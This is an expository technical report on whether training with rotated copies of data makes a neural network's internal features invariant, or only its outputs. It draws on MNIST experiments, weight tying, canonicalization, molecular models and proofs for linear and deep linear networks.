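# Does Data Augmentation Make Neural Networks Invariant, or Only Their Outputs?

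## Background: transformations, augmentation and the ways to make a network invariant

Data augmentation means training a machine-learning model on transformed copies of each example while keeping the example's label. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after a mirror flip or a small shift, so flipping and shifting the pictures in a training set produces more labelled pictures without any new labelling. The usual aim is invariance, which means that the trained model gives the same answer for every copy. Neural networks trained this way often do, but their internal computation may still depend on the flip or the shift, and that is harder to determine.

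### Turning digits

MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits, each a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels. In *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023) rotated these images by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees to study what networks learn from the copies. The four rotations are convenient because they form a group, a set of transformations that can be combined and undone. Following one rotation with another always gives a rotation in the set (270 degrees and then 180 comes to 450, which is the same as 90). The rotation by 0 changes nothing, and every rotation can be reversed by one in the set, as 270 reverses 90. The formal definition also requires that how successive rotations are grouped doesn't affect the result, which is always true of rotations.

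If $x$ is an image and $g$ is a rotation, then $gx$ is the rotated image. The orbit of $x$ is the set of all its rotated versions, so under quarter turns a handwritten 7 has an orbit of four images. A 6 turned upside down looks like a 9, so rotating the images in a dataset with both digits would give nearly identical images different labels. Moskalev and colleagues left out the 9s for this reason. Augmentation assumes that the transformation preserves the label, which someone has to know beforehand.

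A function $f$ is invariant if $f(gx) = f(x)$ for every turn $g$ and every image $x$. A classifier should be invariant, since a 7 on its side is still a 7. A detector, a network that draws a box around the digit, should instead turn the box with the image, so that $f(gx) = g f(x)$. This property is called equivariance. For example, if the 7 sits in the top left corner and the image makes a clockwise quarter-turn, the box should move with the 7 to the top right corner. The $g$ on the right side of the equation acts on boxes instead of pixels, and invariance is the special case in which it does nothing to the output.

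Ordinary networks have neither property by default. Lippmann and Hamprecht (2026), in *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning*, give an example using the ReLU, a common network component that replaces negative numbers with zero. Applying a half-turn to the vector (1, 1) gives (−1, −1), which the ReLU then turns into (0, 0). Applying the ReLU first leaves (1, 1) unchanged, and the half-turn then gives (−1, −1). The results differ, so the ReLU is not equivariant to the half-turn.

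### From pixels to a prediction

A neural network passes its input through a chain of layers, each of which combines the numbers it receives using adjustable weights. The outputs of a hidden layer are its features; the word usually refers to the last hidden layer. From these features the final layer computes one raw score per class, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, and the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

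$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. The logits (2, 1, 0) and (12, 11, 10) both give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Two rotated copies of a digit can therefore have identical probabilities but different logits. They can also have identical logits but different features.

### The augmented loss

Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that grows as predictions move away from the correct labels. Let $\ell$ be the loss on one prediction, and let $x_i$ and $y_i$ be the $i$-th of $n$ training images and its label. Without augmentation, training lowers the average of $\ell(f(x_i), y_i)$ over the dataset. With augmentation, the average also runs over each image's orbit:

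$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{4}\sum_{g \in G}\ell\big(f(gx_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks*, generalise the sum over four turns to a uniform average over the whole group. If the group is infinite, as with turns by any angle, training cannot include every transformed copy, so it uses random draws. One draw at a time is enough in practice. Nowara, Rackers and colleagues (2025), in *Do we need equivariant models for molecule generation?*, gave each molecule one new random rotation per training iteration, so their dataset never grew. The transformations need not form a group, so the same method also applies to crops and colour changes.

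For the detector, $g y_i$ replaces $y_i$, because the correct box turns too. Whether the label changes with the input therefore determines which property the training encourages. *3D-GSRD* (2025), a model of molecules, uses both settings. During pretraining, the target rotates with the molecule, which encourages equivariance. During later training on chemical properties, the target stays the same under those rotations, which encourages invariance.

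Every term in the augmented loss compares a prediction with a label, so the loss never directly compares the network's computations on two copies of the same input. Lyle and colleagues note that augmentation does not generally guarantee an invariant function. It works with any architecture and adds no computation at prediction time, but it requires more computation during training. According to *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026), the error left by random copies shrinks only as the inverse square root of their number, so halving it takes four times as many copies. For polynomial models, a carefully chosen grid of rotations can make the symmetry exact, but the number of rotations in the grid grows at least as the cube of the polynomial's degree.

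### Building the invariance in

Weight tying puts the symmetry into the network's structure. Take a filter $w$, a pattern of weights the size of the image, and use it in all four orientations. With $r$ for the quarter-turn, the layer computes four numbers

$$F_k = \langle r^k w,\, x\rangle, \qquad k = 0, 1, 2, 3,$$

where the brackets mean "multiply matching pixels and add up". Now turn the image. The $k$-th number becomes $\langle r^k w, r x\rangle$. Turning filter and image back together does not change the sum, so this equals $\langle r^{k-1} w, x\rangle$, which is the old $F_{k-1}$. The four numbers have moved one place round a circle, and their maximum or mean is exactly what it was. Whatever later layers compute from that maximum is invariant, for any image at all and even before training. Moskalev and colleagues tied the first layer of a small network in this way and took the result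 as their standard of "genuine invariance". Convolutional networks, the usual architecture for images, do something similar with shifts: they apply one filter at every position.

This guarantee requires the designer to know the group in advance, and the amount of computation grows with the number of transformations. Rotations in three dimensions are harder to handle because there are infinitely many. Lippmann and Hamprecht describe the most widely used solution, in which each feature rotates by a known rule and layers may combine features only in ways that respect these rules. A naive implementation of the combining step takes on the order of $L^6$ operations, where $L$ measures how fine an angular detail the features can hold; a later method reduced this to $L^3$. The equivariant network that Nowara and colleagues trained needed 90 minutes for one pass through the data with only 0.5 million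 parameters, while an unconstrained network with 111 million parameters needed two hours.

Averaging leaves the network as it is and changes how one uses it. Run $f$ on all four turns of the image and take the mean:

$$f^\circ(x) = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{g \in G} f(gx)$$

If $x$ is already turned, the same four terms appear in a different order, so the mean does not change. Invariance is guaranteed whenever the average is exact. Each prediction now takes four runs instead of one, and in general the number of runs grows in proportion to the size of the group. For an infinite group, the average has to be taken over a sample of transformations, so the invariance is again only approximate.

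Canonicalization turns every input to a standard pose before running an ordinary network. A rule for digits might be to turn the image until the side with the most ink is at the bottom. All four rotated copies of a 7 then enter the network as the same picture, so invariance is guaranteed as long as the rule picks a single pose, and the only extra computation is finding that pose. But a digit such as 0 has almost equal ink at its top and bottom, so a few stray pixels can flip the chosen pose by 180 degrees, and the network then receives a quite different image. Lin and Levie (2025), in *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks*, explain that in many cases such jumps are unavoidable if the pose depends on the input alone. Their method also uses the network to choose the pose, searching for the orientation that maximizes the network's confidence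 in each class. They prove that the combined model is continuous, but the separate search for each class adds computation.

### Why scientific models dropped built-in symmetry

A molecule's energy does not depend on its orientation, and the forces on its atoms rotate with the molecule, so a model's energy predictions should be invariant to rotation and its force predictions equivariant. For years, this physical symmetry seemed a strong reason to build the symmetry into the network's architecture.

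AlphaFold 3, a system from Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, weakened that case. It predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins together with the molecules bound to them. Its predecessor, AlphaFold 2, had equivariance built into its architecture. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) replaced the structure-producing part with a diffusion module, a network that starts from random atom positions and removes the noise step by step. This module works on raw coordinates without any equivariant processing. The researchers had already noticed that removing most of the complexity from the corresponding part of AlphaFold 2 did little harm to accuracy, and they found that the new architecture did not require the symmetry. Instead, they applied random rotations and shifts during training. According to lecture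 slides from Princeton University (2026), for each run of the main network, the diffusion module trains on 48 versions of the structure in parallel, each with different random rotations.

*SimpleFold* (2025) predicts how proteins fold using standard Transformer blocks (the architecture behind language models) and is trained on randomly rotated structures. Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, list several more models that use the same approach.

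Only some symmetries are no longer built in, though, and a rough calculation by Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, explains why. An interatomic potential is a model that predicts the energy of a set of atoms and the forces on them. They estimate how many copies of a structure would cover each symmetry at a resolution of 0.1 ångström, roughly the scale on which the energy changes noticeably. Mirroring the structure through a point takes two copies. Rotations take about 20,000, from the area of a sphere of radius 4 ångström divided into squares of side 0.1. Shifts within a periodic box 10 ångström wide take a million, and reorderings of 30 neighbouring atoms take 30!, a number with 33 digits. The rotation figure is an underestimate, because it counts only the positions one distant atom can take and ignores rotation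 about the axis through that atom. The ordering still matches practice, since modern potentials almost always build in shifts and reorderings, while several now leave rotation to the data.

By a strict test, models that have to learn rotational symmetry are much less symmetric than models that have it built in. Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026), in *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, rotated small clusters of atoms and scored how far the predictions of 64 pretrained potentials departed from exact symmetry. Families with built-in rotational equivariance scored above 0.98 and mostly 1.000, while the PET, ORB and AllScAIP models, which have to learn it, scored near 0.000. Even small deviations score near zero, because the score is $e^{-d/\lambda}$, where $d$ is the deviation and $\lambda$ is a tolerance, set at one part in a thousand for symmetry errors. A deviation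 of one percent already scores below 0.0001. Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, compared the symmetry error of a PET model with its ordinary prediction error. The median ratio of symmetry error to prediction error was 10% for energies and 31% for forces that the network predicts directly. The symmetry error is usually smaller than the model's other errors, and averaging over a grid of rotations at prediction time can reduce it further.

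The evidence on accuracy is mixed. Bigi and colleagues found that unconstrained potentials can beat constrained ones in both accuracy and speed on large datasets, although they often need more passes through the data. In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) studied colliding and moving rigid bodies. They found that augmentation closed the gap in data efficiency given enough passes, but equivariant models still performed better at every computing budget tested. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) reports that models with more built-in equivariance improve faster with scale. The main model in *Zatom-1* (2026) follows the AlphaFold 3 approach, yet an appendix shows that an equivariant counterpart trains faster and reaches higher validation scores on molecules. *Pearl* (2025) put an equivariant diffusion module back and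 significantly outperformed AlphaFold 3 at placing drug-like molecules in proteins, but it also added large amounts of synthetic training data, so the improvement can't be attributed to the module alone. In *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models*, Creed, Rein and colleagues (2026) still list the choice between built-in structure and scale among the field's unsolved problems.

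Scientists now depend on models whose symmetry comes from training alone, and good outputs do not show whether a model's internal computation is symmetric too. Nowara and colleagues found that their augmented network reconstructed rotated molecules almost identically, although its internal representations of them differed considerably. The same could be true of the digits. If a network answers "7" for all four turns of a handwritten 7, its internal computation may have become invariant, so that it handles the four pictures as one digit in four poses. Or it may have learned four separate ways of recognising a 7, one for each turn, that all give the same answer. Which of these does data augmentation produce?

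## What it can mean to say that a network is invariant

The equation $f(gx) = f(x)$ can describe any quantity that a network computes from an image, and it may hold for one quantity but not another. If a network outputs the label "7" for all four rotations of a 7, its label is invariant, but its probabilities, logits and features may all change with the rotation. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) points out that people mean different things in different contexts when they call a model "invariant".

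### From the label to the layers

Invariance of the predicted label is the weakest form. The label stays the same as long as the same class has the highest logit, even if the network's confidence changes. Invariant probabilities require the confidence to stay the same too. Invariant logits are a stricter requirement still, because adding the same constant to every logit changes the logits but not the softmax probabilities.

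Invariant features are a much stronger requirement than invariant outputs. In the networks of Moskalev and colleagues, the last hidden layer has 128 units, and the final layer maps their activations to nine logits, one for each digit from 0 to 8. When a linear map takes 128 numbers to nine, there are at least 119 independent directions in which the input can change without changing the output. The features of an upright 7 and a sideways 7 can therefore differ along any of these directions and still produce the same logits.

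If one level of a network is exactly invariant, so is everything computed from that level. Equal features give equal logits, equal logits give equal probabilities, and equal probabilities give the same label, but none of the reverse implications holds.

Invariance is usually undesirable in earlier layers. A 7 consists of a bar and a slanted stem that meet at a certain angle. If one unit responds to bars at any angle and another to stems at any angle, the next layer gets no information about the angle between them. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, tested this on randomly rotated digits. An ordinary convolutional network had an error rate of 5.03%. A weight-tied network that discarded the rotation after every layer had an error rate of 3.21%, and one that kept it until after the last convolution had an error rate of 2.28%.

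Hidden layers therefore need equivariance, but when the image is rotated, their activations can change by a rule other than rotation. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues, 2023) uses "same-equivariance" only for features that transform exactly as the input does. It also gives an example of the general case, in which rotating the image shifts the feature map sideways.

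But equivariance means very little unless the rule is restricted. If a layer loses no information about its input, a rule always exists: recover the image from the activations, turn it, and compute the activations again. Even a layer with random weights would qualify. The ReLU provides a natural restriction. *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* (Bökman and Kahl, 2023) proves that applying an invertible linear map before a ReLU gives the same result as applying it after only if the map reorders the units and perhaps rescales them by positive factors. (The half-turn of the vector (1, 1) failed because it flips signs.) So if a ReLU network is equivariant in every layer under linear rules, "the same computation, transformed" means that turning the image moves the activations to different units, apart from possible rescaling.

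A claim of invariance also has to specify the inputs. Kvinge and colleagues measure invariance on a chosen data distribution, since a user may care only about data the model will be used on. That choice can greatly affect the result. Bökman and Kahl imagine two classes of pictures, each with its own shape, where every picture contains both the original shape and its mirror image. A network with a single filter that detects one shape in one orientation can separate the classes, and mirroring a picture from this dataset never changes the network's output. Mirroring a picture with only one copy of the shape would change it. Requiring every layer to be equivariant would make this small network worse, because its only filter would have to be mirror-symmetric. Real images may have a similar property. Elephant skin shows its texture in many orientations within one photograph, so a network with limited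 capacity may do better by learning several textures in one orientation each than one texture in every orientation.

### Two measures of error

Moskalev and colleagues measure invariance in the probabilities and in the logits separately. Write $p(x)$ for the probabilities and $z(x)$ for the logits that the network computes from image $x$. The probability error uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and adds it up over the dataset $D$ and the group $G$:

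$$\sum_{x \in D}\sum_{g \in G}\;\sum_k p_k(x)\,\ln\frac{p_k(x)}{p_k(gx)}$$

The logit error takes half the squared distance between the two sets of logits:

$$\sum_{x \in D}\sum_{g \in G}\;\frac{1}{2}\sum_k \big(z_k(x) - z_k(gx)\big)^2$$

A few invented logits for a three-class problem show how differently the two behave. The probability error is in nats because it uses the natural logarithm.

| Logits for $x$ | Logits for $gx$ | Same label? | Probability error | Logit error |
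|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0, 0) | (7, 2, 2) | yes | 0 | 6 |
| (5, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 0) | yes | 0.055 | 2 |
| (0.1, 0, 0) | (0, 0.1, 0) | no | 0.003 | 0.01 |

Changing the logits from (5, 0, 0) to (7, 2, 2) raises each by 2. The logit error is half of 4 + 4 + 4, or 6, but the probabilities stay at about 0.987, 0.0066 and 0.0066. Changing the logits from (5, 0, 0) to (3, 0, 0) lowers only the first, so the logit error is half of 4, or 2. But the probability of the top class falls from 0.987 to 0.909, and each of the others rises from 0.0066 to 0.0453. The top class contributes 0.0805 to the KL divergence and the other two together subtract 0.0255, which leaves 0.055.

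Moskalev and colleagues call the logit error the stricter measure, because a logit error of zero guarantees a probability error of zero but not the other way round. This holds only at exactly zero. In the table, the pair with identical probabilities has the largest logit error, so a large logit error doesn't necessarily mean that anything a user sees has changed. Small errors don't guarantee a stable label either. The pair with the smallest logit error is the only one whose label changes, because the network was almost undecided between two classes. Subtracting the mean from each set of logits before comparing them would remove the part of the logit error that doesn't affect the probabilities.

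The KL divergence also depends on which copy comes first. With (3, 0, 0) as the reference, the error for the same pair is 0.100 instead of 0.055. Kvinge and colleagues avoid choosing a reference copy by comparing each prediction with the mean prediction over the orbit. If these two copies made up the whole orbit, the average error would be 0.017. Values from papers that use different definitions are not comparable, even when they all report a "KL divergence".

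### Invariant features and invariant outputs

Kvinge and colleagues split a network into a feature extractor $f_1$ and a classifier $f_2$, so that $f(x) = f_2(f_1(x))$. They prove that if $f_1$ is invariant, so is $f$, but that $f$ can be invariant even if neither $f_1$ nor $f_2$ is.

The proof of the former takes one line: if $f_1(gx) = f_1(x)$, then $f_2$ receives the same input in both cases and must return the same output. For the latter, one example is enough. Let the input be a single number and let the transformation flip its sign. Take

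$$f_1(x) = x + 1, \qquad f_2(z) = (z-1)^2.$$

The inputs 3 and −3 have the features 4 and −2, but both give the output 9. In general $f(x) = x^2$, so the network is perfectly invariant to flipping the sign of its input. The feature extractor is not invariant, and flipping the sign of a feature changes the output of $f_2$.

Something like this happens in real networks. Kvinge and colleagues found that when images were rotated, the output probabilities of untrained convolutional networks with random weights were far more invariant than those of trained networks, although the untrained networks' features were much less invariant. They suspect that untrained networks respond weakly to their input.

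In the small example, flipping the sign of $x$ turns the feature $z$ into $2 - z$, which is a fixed rule. Under that rule, $f_1$ is equivariant and $f_2$ is invariant, so the whole computation is symmetric. It looked asymmetric only because flipping the sign of $z$ was the wrong rule to test. A finding that a layer "is not equivariant" therefore applies only to the rules someone tried.

### Four imagined networks

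In this report, a network is internally invariant if its computation on a rotated image is a transformed copy of its computation on the original, or if the two computations become the same before the decision.

A network that works as a lookup table compares the image with every picture in a stored list and returns the label of the exact match, or "unknown" if there is none. If the list contains each training digit in all four turns, turning the image moves the match from one entry to that entry's turned copy, so the table is internally invariant. This holds even though the table cannot recognise any new digit, because internal invariance concerns only the symmetry, and the table returns "unknown" for a new digit in all four turns. If random augmentation filled the list and missed some turns, the table would not be internally invariant, because it could, for example, recognise a certain 7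 upright but return "unknown" for the same 7 on its side.

A network can have four detectors for the digit 7, one per orientation, and report the strongest response. Having separate detectors doesn't rule out internal invariance, since a weight-tied network also has one per orientation. It depends on whether the detectors are exact rotated copies of each other. Cohen and Welling similarly note that if an ordinary convolutional network happens to learn rotated copies of a filter, its stack of feature maps is equivariant, although no single map is.

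A four-pixel image is enough to show the difference. If the pixels are numbered clockwise, a quarter-turn moves every value one place along and the last value to the front. A weight-tied layer uses the filter (3, 1, 0, 0) and its rotated copies (0, 3, 1, 0), (0, 0, 3, 1) and (1, 0, 0, 3). An untied version changes (0, 3, 1, 0) to (0, 3, 0, 1) and keeps the other filters. The training set contains only images with one bright pixel.

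| Image | Tied responses | Tied output | Untied responses | Untied output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 3, 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 3, 0, 0, 1 | 3 |
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1, 3, 0, 0 | 3 | 1, 3, 0, 0 | 3 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 1, 3, 0 | 3 | 0, 0, 3, 0 | 3 |
| (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0, 0, 1, 3 | 3 | 0, 1, 1, 3 | 3 |
| (1, 1, 0, 0), unfamiliar | 4, 3, 0, 1 | 4 | 4, 3, 0, 1 | 4 |
| (0, 1, 1, 0), unfamiliar | 1, 4, 3, 0 | 4 | 1, 3, 3, 0 | 3 |

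On the whole training set, both versions give the same output for every turn. In the tied version, each turn only moves the responses one place along. In the untied version, their values also change, since (0, 0, 3, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 3) contain different numbers, so the network's responses are asymmetric even where its output is invariant. When two neighbouring pixels are bright, which never happens in the training set, this asymmetry affects the output, and one turn gives 4 while the next gives 3.

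**A network can first turn the image upright**, which is called canonicalization. The part that finds the pose cannot be invariant, because it has to distinguish a sideways 7 from an upright one. But if it finds the pose consistently, every step after the correction is the same for all four copies, so the network is internally invariant from that point on.

A network that gives every image the same probabilities has an invariant output on all inputs, but it is useless. Invariance alone is therefore not a sign of quality, and training can push a real network some way towards this extreme. A constant output also does not require symmetric layers. Bökman and Kahl describe a network with two inputs whose first layer reads only one of them and whose second layer multiplies the result by zero. Swapping the inputs changes the hidden value but not the output. If the first layer also multiplied by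 zero, the network would compute the same function with every layer equivariant.

### Does it matter what happens inside?

Given those two constant networks, one could object to the whole distinction on the grounds that a network is invariant if its output stays the same for every rotation of every possible image, and that how it computes the output is an implementation detail. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call two networks functionally equivalent if their outputs are equal for all inputs. They argue that an explanation of a prediction should be the same for both, because different settings of a large network's weights often compute the same function, and training may end at any of them.

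The objection is correct about functions that are invariant on every input. For many networks, invariance on every input requires the hidden layers to be largely symmetric too. *A Classification of G-Invariant Shallow Neural Networks* (Agrawal and Ostrowski, 2022) proves this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and finite groups such as the quarter-turns. A ReLU unit is flat on one side of a boundary and slopes on the other, so it puts a crease in the function along that boundary. If a turn leaves the function unchanged, it must also leave the pattern of creases unchanged. Unless the turn maps a crease onto itself, that crease needs a turned partner, which only another unit can supply. In a network without redundant units, the hidden units must therefore be turned copies of each other, up to a change of sign.

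For deeper networks, Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, reach a similar conclusion by a different argument:

1. Instead of turning the image, turn the filters of the first layer the other way. This gives a new set of weights that computes $f(gx)$.
2. Since $f$ is invariant on every input, the new weights compute the same function as the old ones.
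3. Suppose the weights are identifiable, which means that any two settings with the same function differ only by a symmetry of the hidden layers, such as a reordering of units.
4. Then turning the image must have the same effect as applying such a symmetry in each hidden layer. Every layer is equivariant.

The assumption in step 3 is the weak point. Mathematicians have proved a suitable version of it for tanh networks and several other types, but it remains an open problem for deep ReLU networks. One obstacle is that $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = x$, so two units can cancel each other's creases and pass their input through unchanged. The theorem also doesn't cover skip connections, which carry activations past a layer and are standard in modern networks. It may also require first changing the weights of inactive units, as in the constant network above.

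Both theorems require the output to be exactly invariant on every input. Testing cannot establish this, because there are $256^{784}$ possible 28-by-28 images with 256 grey levels and a test set contains only some thousands of them. An experimenter observes only that a network's outputs are nearly the same across the orbits of familiar images. The objection does not apply to such a network, and its interior could matter for at least three things: unfamiliar inputs, reuse of the features, and explanations.

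Unfamiliar inputs show the difference most directly. The untied detectors were perfect on every training image but failed on a picture with one more bright pixel. The theorems also imply that if a network meets their conditions and its active units show no symmetry, its output must change when some input is rotated, even if no one has found that input yet. They don't show whether that input is a plausible photograph or meaningless noise.

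Reuse matters because engineers often keep a trained feature extractor and put a new classifier on top. If the features are invariant, Kvinge and colleagues' result guarantees that any new classifier will be invariant too, even if it is trained without turned images. There is no such guarantee if only the old classifier's output was invariant. In the example with $f_1(x) = x + 1$, a new classifier that simply returned the feature would give 4 for one copy and −2 for the other, even though $f$ is invariant on every input, so the objection fails here. But invariant features are a disadvantage if the new task is to tell a 6 from a 9, because they don't preserve the orientation that distinguishes the two.

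Explanations are a less straightforward case. A saliency map estimates how much each pixel contributed to a prediction, and Moskalev and colleagues compare such maps across an orbit to look for different routes to the same answer. They use integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced. It starts from a neutral baseline $x'$, such as a black image, moves in a straight line to the real image, and adds up how strongly the output $f$ responds to each pixel $i$ along the way:

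$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

This formula depends on the function $f$ alone, not on how the hidden layers compute it. If $f$ is invariant on every input, its gradients turn with the image. If the baseline also looks the same after a turn, as a black image does, the whole map turns with the image, whatever the hidden layers do. *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (2023) tested explanation methods on invariant models and found that maps based on a non-invariant baseline were not guaranteed to turn with the input.

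Integrated gradients therefore cannot show whether a network processes two rotations of an image differently inside if its output is invariant everywhere. Older methods such as DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation can give different maps for functionally equivalent networks, but Sundararajan and colleagues consider this a defect, because the maps may reflect unimportant details of the implementation. If integrated gradients with a black baseline give mismatched maps for two rotations of a 7, the output must vary under rotation somewhere on or near the path from black to the finished digit. That path consists of dimmed copies of the digit, most of which were not in the training data.

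## What the training objective asks for, and what it can guarantee

Training on rotated copies determines what a network does with those copies. For inputs outside the training set, such as the dimmed digits between black and full brightness, it may determine nothing or it may force exact invariance, depending on the kind of model and how varied the data are.

Lyle and colleagues start by observing that augmentation minimizes a symmetrized loss, which is different from searching for a symmetric function. Any network can be turned into a second one by rotating every image a quarter-turn before it goes in. The second network receives the same four copies of each training image in a different order, so the two have exactly the same loss. This is true even if the rotation changes the network's outputs, so this symmetry of the loss does not favour an invariant network.

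For any model, the symmetrized loss removes chance imbalances in the training set by averaging over orbits. For example, a small training set can contain mostly upright objects even if upright and sideways ones are equally common in the world. If the world is symmetric in this way, the symmetrized loss has the same expected value as the ordinary loss and no larger variance, so it is at least as reliable an estimate of how good a network is. This does not establish that the best network is symmetric.

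### A linear model with four inputs

A very small example is enough to see what can go wrong. It has four inputs and one output:

$$f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3 + w_4x_4$$

The symmetry swaps input 1 with input 2 and, at the same time, input 3 with input 4. Swapping twice changes nothing, so the group has two elements. The model is invariant exactly when $w_1 = w_2$ and $w_3 = w_4$.

Suppose the training set contains only (1, 0, 0, 0), with target 1. Augmentation adds (0, 1, 0, 0) with the same target. With squared error, the augmented loss is

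$$\frac{1}{2}\left[(w_1 - 1)^2 + (w_2 - 1)^2\right].$$

The weights $w_3$ and $w_4$ do not appear in the loss. Gradient descent takes $w_1$ and $w_2$ to 1 and leaves the other two at their random starting values, say 0.3 and −0.2. The loss is now zero, and the model gives 1 for both training inputs. But it gives 0.3 for (0, 0, 1, 0) and −0.2 for the swapped copy (0, 0, 0, 1). Every weight vector $(1, 1, a, b)$ has zero loss, but the model is invariant only when $a = b$.

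MNIST digits leave the same kind of gap, because the corner pixels are always black and a quarter-turn only moves one corner to another. The corner weights of a linear classifier therefore never receive a gradient, with or without augmentation.

For linear models, Lyle and colleagues prove that augmentation does produce invariance once such gaps are closed. If the transformations act linearly, the inputs span the space and the loss is strictly convex, then the weights that minimize the augmented loss are invariant. Inputs span the space if every possible input is a weighted sum of them. A loss is strictly convex if the point halfway between two different predictions always has a lower loss than the two predictions have on average. A short argument shows why this works for the swap:

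1. Let $w$ minimize the augmented loss, and let $w'$ be the same weights after the swap. Both have the same loss, because the swap only exchanges the two members of each orbit.
2. Suppose $w$ and $w'$ gave different predictions for some training input. By strict convexity, the weights halfway between them would have a lower loss than either. That is impossible, because $w$ is already a minimum.
3. So $w$ and $w'$ agree on all training inputs. If those inputs span the space, they agree on every input, and $w = w'$.

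Only step 3 fails in the example. The weights (1, 1, 0.3, −0.2) and (1, 1, −0.2, 0.3) give the same outputs on both training inputs, which span only two of the four dimensions. One more training example would fix this. If (0, 0, 1, 0) has target 0.5, augmentation adds (0, 0, 0, 1) with the same target, and the only minimum is (1, 1, 0.5, 0.5). Weight decay, a small penalty on the size of the weights, would also work, because it pulls both unused weights to zero.

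The proof does not carry over to ordinary networks. Step 2 assumes that averaging two sets of weights averages their predictions, which holds only if the predictions are linear in the weights. The untied detectors from the four-pixel network are a counterexample. They have zero loss with a target of 3, and their training images, each with one bright pixel, span the whole space, but their output was not invariant when two neighbouring pixels were bright. Lyle and colleagues report a similar failure in real networks trained on rotated digits. As the networks' outputs came to vary less across rotations of digits, they varied more across rotations of clothing pictures.

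### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network lies between the linear model and an ordinary network. It has several layers of weights but no ReLU between them, so the layers multiply out to a single matrix $W = W_L \cdots W_1$. If the narrowest layer has $r$ units, $W$ has rank at most $r$, so the outputs depend on at most $r$ weighted sums of the inputs. Step 2 fails under this rank limit because the average of two rank-1 matrices can have rank 2, and a network with a one-unit bottleneck cannot represent a rank-2 matrix.

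Duan and Montúfar (2025), in *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks*, prove that augmentation still leads to invariance here. They compare it with hard-wiring, which allows only invariant matrices. The two methods have the same global minimum and the same critical points, which are the matrices where the gradient is zero and gradient descent could stop. Every critical point except the global minimum is a saddle, where the loss still decreases in some direction.

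Because the loss is the squared error, finding the best $W$ amounts to finding the matrix of rank at most $r$ that is closest to a target matrix, which depends only on the data. Augmenting with the whole group makes this target invariant because it averages over the group. Any matrix is a sum of rank-1 singular components, and those of an invariant matrix are also invariant. The closest matrix of rank $r$ keeps the $r$ largest components of the target. The other critical points keep different selections of $r$ components, so they are invariant too.

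Duan and Montúfar also study a third method, which trains on the original data with a penalty on the difference between $W$ and its transformed version. At any finite penalty strength, the minimum is only approximately invariant. As the strength grows, the minimum moves continuously towards the hard-wired one. The penalty also adds critical points where training can stall, although these are all saddles. If the four-input model had four outputs and a bottleneck of one unit, augmentation and hard-wiring would each have two critical points, the minimum and one saddle, because only two independent sums, $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_3 + x_4$, are invariant under the swap. The penalized problem would have four critical points.

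The theorem assumes squared error, transformations that preserve lengths (as rotations and swaps do), the whole group in the training set, singular components of distinct sizes, and inputs that span the space. The inputs in the example with a single training orbit don't span the space, so adding depth would not fix it. The first-layer weights attached to inputs 3 and 4 would still receive no gradient.

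The theorem is about $W$ as a whole, but it also has a consequence for the network's internal features. We can split the network at its narrowest layer and write $W = BA$, where $A$ computes the $r$ features and $B$ turns them into outputs. If $W$ has its full rank $r$, then $B$ cannot map two different feature vectors to the same output, so invariant outputs require invariant features at that layer. This argument fails for wider layers, such as the layer of 128 features in the networks of Moskalev and colleagues, which have nine logits.

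To illustrate the theorem, Duan and Montúfar trained a two-layer linear network with five hidden units on 1,000 MNIST digits in all four rotations. They shrank the images to 14 by 14 pixels and left out the 9s. An invariant $W$ must have equal weights for any four pixels that rotate into each other, and during training these weights converged to nearly the same values. But the non-invariant part of $W$ grew before it shrank towards zero, so stopping early could leave the network less symmetric than it was at the start. Augmentation also needed four times as many samples as hard-wiring and about four times as many parameters.

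For nonlinear networks there is no such theorem, and in Duan and Montúfar's trials more expressive models had more difficulty learning invariance from data.

### The average of many networks

In the four-input example, the values of $w_3$ and $w_4$ were left to chance. Suppose we train many models from random starting weights with mean zero. Each ends with weights $(1, 1, a, b)$, where $a$ and $b$ differ from model to model. The average of these models approaches $(1, 1, 0, 0)$, which is invariant even though the individual models are not. The typical gap between the averages of $a$ and $b$ shrinks as one over the square root of the number of models, so with 100 models it is a tenth of the gap in a single model.

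The mean model is invariant during training as well as at the end. If gradient descent takes very small steps with learning rate $\eta$, the mean model after time $t$ is

$$\bar f_t(x) = (1 - e^{-\eta t})(x_1 + x_2),$$

which treats inputs 1 and 2 alike at every moment.

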